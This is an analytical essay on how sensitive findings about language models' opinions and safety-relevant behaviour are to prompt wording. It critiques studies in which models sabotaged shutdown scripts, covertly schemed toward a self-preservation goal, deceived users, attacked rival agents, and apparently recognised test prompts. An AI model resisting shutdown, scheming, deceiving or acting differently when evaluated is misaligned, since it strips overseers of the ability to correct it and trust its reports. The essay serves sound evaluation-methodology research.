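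Reviewers or critics of the hypothesis could also propose prompts before anyone sees the results. They have no reason to favour wordings that support the hypothesis, so if their prompts lead to the same conclusion, the authors can't have produced it by choosing the wording.

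## Do claims about a model's values and behaviour survive rewording?

When a language model labels texts for a study, people can check its work by labelling the same texts, but they have no such check when the model itself is the subject. Someone who wants to know whether a model favours higher taxes on the rich, for example, has to infer its view from its answers.

Saying that a model holds a view implies that it would express the same view if someone reworded the question, reordered the options or asked for an essay, so researchers have to show this stability before they report a view. Consistent answers across paraphrases aren't enough, because a model that always picks the first option will give the same answer to every paraphrase that keeps the options in the same order, even if it has no view on the question.

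### The Political Compass Test

*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) examines a popular online questionnaire with 62 statements, such as "all authority should be questioned". Each statement has four options, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and none is neutral. The answers place a respondent on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian. Researchers had given this test to language models in twelve earlier papers, ten of which used prompts meant to force a choice.

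Without such a prompt, four of the ten models in the new study never picked an option, and even the most compliant one didn't pick one for about a quarter of the statements. The researchers read 100 of these invalid responses. In 95 of them, the model stressed that it couldn't express an opinion, and in 63 it gave arguments for both sides.

They then forced two models to choose an answer at temperature 0, and varied only the opening question, using ten wordings. Asking GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion instead of how it "perceives" the statements moved its score from (−1.5, −1.9) to (−3.2, −4.4), which is further left and more libertarian. The shift is larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's own chart for 2020. For 23 of the 62 statements, GPT-3.5 agreed under some of the ten wordings and disagreed under others. Mistral 7B did the same for 14.

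The models' answers also depended on the format. When the prompts asked for a blog post or a similar text with a clear stance, GPT-3.5 mostly disagreed with 19 statements that it had mostly agreed with in the multiple-choice format, and Mistral did the same with 23. Neither model moved from disagreement to agreement on any statement. Such a one-sided shift looks more like a general tendency to agree in the multiple-choice format than many separate changes of opinion.

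Röttger and colleagues recommend "local" claims, which are limited to a specific setting, over "global" ones about a model's values. In their results, both models' exact positions on the chart changed across the ten multiple-choice wordings, but both models always stayed in the left-libertarian quarter, so a claim about their general direction would have survived this test.

### Changing the answer options

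Later models had similar problems. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They reversed the order of the options, or asked for the number of an option instead of its text. On a scale from 0 to 1, the shift in the average answer often exceeded 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the survey data. A change of format could therefore shift a model's average answer by more than the typical difference between countries. The comparison doesn't measure how much reversing the options would shift people's answers, so it doesn't show that models are less stable than people.

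Khan and colleagues also looked for values that models might reveal indirectly. They had GPT-4o rewrite cover letters to express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism, and asked models which version they preferred. Telling the model to judge as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach significantly changed its preferences on three of six cultural dimensions. The researchers consider the change of role trivial, but an applicant and a manager might reasonably look for different things in a letter.

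In their last experiment, Khan and colleagues re-examined a finding by Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. The earlier study had made the model choose between two outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or in another. Khan and colleagues compared 11 countries in pairs and offered GPT-4o either four options, each favouring one side or the other, or five, including "No preference". The model favoured some countries over others when it had four options, but chose "No preference" every time when it had five.

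They conclude that such preferences are largely a product of the question format. But adding a neutral option changes which answers are possible, so it is more than a rewording. Choosing that option also doesn't prove indifference, just as a recruiter may deny having any preference and still favour some applicants. The experiment supports the narrower claims that GPT-4o declines to rank lives by nationality when it is given a neutral option and ranks them unequally when it isn't. The unequal ranking could matter for software that has to decide where to send limited aid.

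### Opinion questions and factual questions

Rewording also changes answers to factual questions, so an unstable opinion might only reflect a model's general sensitivity to wording. Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, using models from four families, three sets of factual questions and three sets of opinion questions, including the Political Compass Test. All prompts required the model to choose one option, and the temperature was 0. For each question and type of change to the prompt, consistency is the share of prompt variants that received the most common answer. If nine out of ten variants get "agree", consistency is 0.9.

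| Type of change | Factual questions | Opinion questions |
|---|---|---|
| Order of options | 0.485 | 0.328 |
| Layout | 0.873 | 0.743 |
| Option labels | 0.827 | 0.771 |
| Paraphrase | 0.938 | 0.888 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.938 | 0.917 |
| Logically equivalent instruction | 0.943 | 0.928 |
| Synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 |
| Average | 0.849 | 0.787 |

Opinions were less stable on average, but changing a few words made little difference to either kind of question. The gap was 5 points for paraphrases and less than 1 point for synonyms. Changing the layout affected opinions much more.

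The figures for the order of options are doubtful. The most common answer to a question is at least as frequent as the correct one, so average consistency can't be lower than average accuracy. A consistency of 0.485 would therefore mean that the models got fewer than half of the factual questions right after reordering, which is surprisingly low for tests like ARC and MMLU. The analysis may have compared letters instead of the options they stood for, which would count a model as inconsistent even if it chose the same option each time. Without this row, the averages are 0.91 for factual questions and 0.86 for opinions, so opinions are still less stable, but by less than 5 points.

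Kamal and colleagues suggest that models treat small changes in an opinion question as cues about how to respond. A simpler possibility is that two options are nearly tied more often for opinions than for facts the model knows, so a small shift in probability is more likely to reverse the greedy answer. Researchers would need the probabilities, or many sampled answers to each prompt, to tell these explanations apart.

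### Patterns that stay stable

Some tendencies are easy to find under many prompts. Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, gave 16 open models 36 short openings that name no topic, such as "Actually," or "Let's break this down." They left out the formatting that marks a text as a conversation, because with it the models tended to ask what the user wanted. They collected 256,000 texts and had one of the 16 models, GPT-OSS-120B, label the topics. On a sample of the texts, labels from a Gemini and a Claude model showed the same general patterns.

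OpenAI's GPT-OSS models wrote about programming in 27% of texts and mathematics in 25%. The Llama models wrote the most literature (9%), and the DeepSeek models wrote about religion in 4.6% of texts, compared with less than 0.05% for GPT-OSS. A simple classifier could identify the model family from a single text 80% of the time.

To check whether these patterns depended on particular prompts, Kwon and Zou split the openings into two halves, each with three openings from every one of the six styles. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two halves' topic distributions averaged only 0.06. But both halves had the same mix of styles, and style affected the topics. Openings like "This article presents," led to more medicine and biology, while several other styles mostly led to mathematics and programming. The topic preferences are therefore stable for this mix of prompts, but another mix would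 give different percentages. A model can also write often about religion without favouring it, so a preferred topic isn't a value.

Some evidence suggests that models' political views are stable too. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) relies on a 2024 study by David Rozado, which found that models leaned in the same political direction across different questionnaires. This fits Röttger and colleagues' finding that the general direction survives rewording. But Rozado's result is about questionnaires, and a model that leans left on all of them might not do so when it summarizes a news article.

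### Tests of shutdown resistance, scheming and deception

Safety researchers place models in made-up situations to see whether the models deceive people, disobey or resist being switched off. Small changes to the instructions can affect the results very strongly.

One well-known test comes from Palisade Research, an organization that studies risks from AI agents. A model solves a series of math problems, requesting them one at a time, until a message announces that the next request will shut down its machine. Some models sabotaged the shutdown. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) describes a similar test of Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs per version. A run counted as compliant only if the model made the next request immediately.

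| Instructions and situation | Compliance |
|---|---|
| Solve the problems, with no advance mention of a shutdown | 7% |
| Also: a shutdown message may appear, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Also: allowing the shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| Also: the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| No priority stated, but the shutdown comes after the task is finished | 100% |

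The 93% in the first row is the rate of non-compliance, which includes saving results or submitting answers early as well as sabotaging the shutdown. The researchers conclude that the model didn't comply because it was unclear which of two conflicting instructions to follow. The last two rows support this explanation, since a drive to survive should have caused non-compliance there too. With the clarified instructions, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in every run.

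These versions give the model different information, so they aren't paraphrases. But Palisade had also tried to make the priority clear in its own words, and some resistance remained. Google DeepMind also found that Palisade's prompts worked less well than its own. Full compliance in 1,000 runs is therefore strong evidence that the model follows one set of instructions (the true failure rate is probably below 0.3%), but much weaker evidence that it follows others with the same purpose.

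*SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) varied the situation more systematically. It measures *scheming*, which means covertly pursuing goals that conflict with what the model's developers or users want. In each of its 400 scenarios, a model with software tools has to do a harmless task, and the researchers can add a long-term goal, pressure or monitoring. In one scenario, an AI security auditor at a bank is told that its long-term goal is to secure its own continued deployment. With no additions, the rate of scheming was between 22% and 32%, depending on the model. Pressure alone added 2 to 8 percentage points, while an explicit long-term goal raised the rate to between 74% and 81%.

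The increase is too large to be due to chance, but the rates are weak evidence about ordinary use. The researchers kept a scenario only if at least one of four models had schemed in it when given a goal and a hint. The monitor that detected scheming is also questionable. In a comparison with human judgements, it caught every case of scheming, and its accuracy and its precision (the share of flagged runs that people also judged to be scheming) were both 83.03%. Those figures are possible only if it flagged every run in the sample, including the 17% that people considered harmless. Some of the 22% to 32% could therefore be false alarms.

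Pressure mattered more in *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026), which tests seven models on software development. The overall rate of active deception was 50% with neutral prompts, 56% with a promised reward and 68% under pressure, but the reward lowered the rate for GLM-5.2 from 63% to 49%. In *DecepEval* (2026), inducements to deceive increased deception in all nine models but could also reverse their ranking. A statement like "model A is more honest than model B" may therefore hold only under the conditions of the test.

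Small samples can make such effects look more certain than they are. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) put pairs of agents in a simulation with too little energy for both. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83.3% of trials, but in only 16.7% when the prompt called the situation a game. These percentages, and the spread of the other results in the same table, correspond to six trials per prompt, with five attacks without the game wording and one with it. A permutation test on those counts gives a p-value of 0.08.

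*Think Before You Lie* (2026) asked models to choose between an honest and a deceptive option in moral dilemmas. It paraphrased the prompts, changed their punctuation and swapped the order of the two options. Honest answers rarely changed, but many deceptive ones became honest. The paper takes this as a sign that deception is an inherently less stable state of the model.

But the same asymmetry appears whenever honest answers are more common. Suppose a model answers honestly in 90% of cases under each of two wordings, and changing the wording turns 5% of all cases from honest to deceptive and another 5% from deceptive to honest. Then 5.6% of the honest answers change (5 out of 90), compared with 50% of the deceptive ones (5 out of 10). This is regression to the mean, the tendency of cases selected for an unusual result to look more ordinary when repeated. Showing that deception is especially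 fragile would require comparing it with honest answers that are equally rare.

### The comparison with ape language research

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) argues that research on scheming repeats the mistakes of ape-language research in the 1960s and 1970s, when several researchers believed they had taught apes human language. The chimpanzee Washoe, for example, signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. The psychologist Herbert Terrace then recorded every exchange with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had unconsciously prompted the signs they hoped to see.

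Summerfield and colleagues criticise the scheming literature for relying on anecdotes, often lacking control conditions, having no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describing results in language that implies beliefs and desires. The lack of controls and the lack of a clear theory bear most directly on prompts. If researchers instruct a model to underperform and it does, they have shown only that it follows instructions. If they tell it both to solve problems at all costs and to shut itself down, it may waver between the two. A model might waver in the same way if its instructions favoured one dessert and other information in the prompt favoured another, and nobody would consider that dangerous.

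The paper also answers objections its authors expect. One is that a single alarming case is enough when the worst outcome would be catastrophic. They reply that such a case is a useful warning, but only repetition can distinguish a tendency from a mistake, just as one wrong line call doesn't show that a tennis player cheats. Another objection is that a model capable of scheming is dangerous whether or not it tends to scheme. They accept some risk but consider it much smaller, because people can tell a fully compliant model what to do. This reply is less convincing for models that many people can instruct, since some of those people may have bad intentions.

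A third objection is that waiting for rigorous evidence could be too risky. Summerfield and colleagues answer that the stakes shouldn't influence how researchers judge the evidence. They are right, but developers still have to decide how much evidence they need before taking precautions, and a precaution that takes little money or effort may be sensible even if the evidence is weak.

A commenter on Google DeepMind's post replies differently to this kind of argument, pointing out that the model in the shutdown test may have reasoned that it couldn't finish its task if someone switched it off. The same reasoning applies to almost any task, which is why many safety researchers expect capable systems to resist shutdown. An explicit instruction may outweigh that reasoning without removing it, and developers can't write an instruction against every harmful step that might help with a task. One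 of the Google DeepMind researchers answers that all the results can be explained by the model following instructions and trying to finish this particular task. On that view, the test gives no additional evidence of a general drive for self-preservation, though it doesn't rule one out.

The two sides agree on most of the facts but disagree about whether resisting shutdown for the sake of one task is already the dangerous behaviour or only a misunderstanding. A better test would vary the task, the time horizon and the clarity of the instructions separately, and check whether resistance grows as staying switched on becomes more useful.

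Newer studies have adopted some of these suggestions. *Propensity Inference* (2026) measured how twelve features of the environment affect unsanctioned behaviour, and took precautions against regression to the mean. It found that conflicts and threats increase such behaviour. Even so, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rated self-preservation only weakly plausible based on the two studies it reviewed, because role-play and instruction-following could still explain their results.

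### Possibility, rate and disposition

Much of this dispute comes from treating three different claims as one.

| Claim | Evidence required | What a new wording without the behaviour shows |
|---|---|---|
| The behaviour can occur | One verified case with the full prompt | Nothing against the claim |
| It occurs at a given rate in use | Repeated runs on a representative sample of real prompts | The rate is lower, in proportion to how often people use that wording |
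| It reflects a stable disposition | Similar results across wordings and scenarios, and controls for other explanations | The claim is wrong or needs a condition |

Palisade's results establish the first claim for shutdown sabotage. Such cases still need careful description, because "the model tried to survive" is one explanation of the observed fact that the model disabled the shutdown script.

For the second claim, let $w_v$ be the share of real requests that use wording $v$, and $r_v$ the rate of the behaviour under that wording. The rate in use is then

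$$R = \sum_v w_v r_v$$

Suppose a behaviour appears in 20% of runs under one wording out of ten, and never under the other nine. If all ten wordings are equally common, the rate in use is 2%. A researcher who picks one wording at random and runs it 100 times has a 90% chance of picking one of the other nine and seeing nothing. Otherwise, the researcher sees the behaviour about 20 times and may report a rate of 20%, which is ten times too high. If the researcher instead runs each wording ten times, which also takes 100 runs, the probability of seeing the behaviour at least once is $1 - 0.8^{10} = 0.89$.

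Both designs produce two cases on average. A single wording usually produces none and occasionally about 20, while ten wordings usually produce between one and four. Spreading the runs over many wordings is therefore a better way to find rare behaviour than repeating one. But even if a researcher tests ten randomly chosen wordings thoroughly enough to catch every risky one, and finds none, up to 26% of all wordings could still trigger the behaviour (at 95% confidence, since $0.74^{10} \approx 0.05$).

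The weights $w_v$ are usually unknown for safety tests, because the scenarios are invented. If the risky wording made up one request in 1,000 instead of one in ten, the rate would fall to 0.02%, but a service with a million requests a day would still produce about 200 cases. Models may also process tests differently from real requests. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activity labelled most prompts in several sets of deception tests as test-like. This is a reason not to treat a test result as the rate in use, though it doesn't prove that the model behaves differently in tests.

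### Does variation refute a disposition?

A disposition can depend on conditions. Salt is soluble in water even though it doesn't dissolve in oil. A model that schemes in 80% of runs when given an explicit long-term goal, and in 25% without one, may likewise have a stable tendency to pursue such goals covertly. Part of a prompt's effect also comes from what it tells the model about its situation, and a sensible agent would respond to that information too.

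However, a conditional claim has to predict new results. "The model agrees when asked for its thoughts and disagrees when asked for its view" describes GPT-3.5's answers to one statement about sex outside marriage. If the rule failed for other statements, it would only describe past answers. To test it, a researcher can state the rule in advance, as in a preregistered study, and check it on scenarios and wordings that weren't used to find it.

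The condition also has to be the right one. The self-preservation goal in *SchemeArena*'s bank example is part of the model's instructions, so a high rate of covertly pursuing it may reflect a disposition to follow whatever goal the prompt contains. Researchers could test this by substituting a harmless goal that conflicts with the task just as strongly, such as promoting a particular dessert. If the model covertly pursued both goals at the same rate, self-preservation would not help explain its behaviour.

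Variation in a model's answers sometimes shows that it has no settled view. Röttger and colleagues found that a model gave the same answer to some statements under every wording, while its answers to others varied as if drawn from a range of opinions. They suggest that the models were somewhere between a single stable character and a collection of many. When answers vary in this way, their range is the finding to report. If the model agrees with a statement in between 40% and 60% of sampled responses under every reasonable wording, the claim that it has no consistent opinion on that statement survives rewording, even though its most likely answer changes with the wording.
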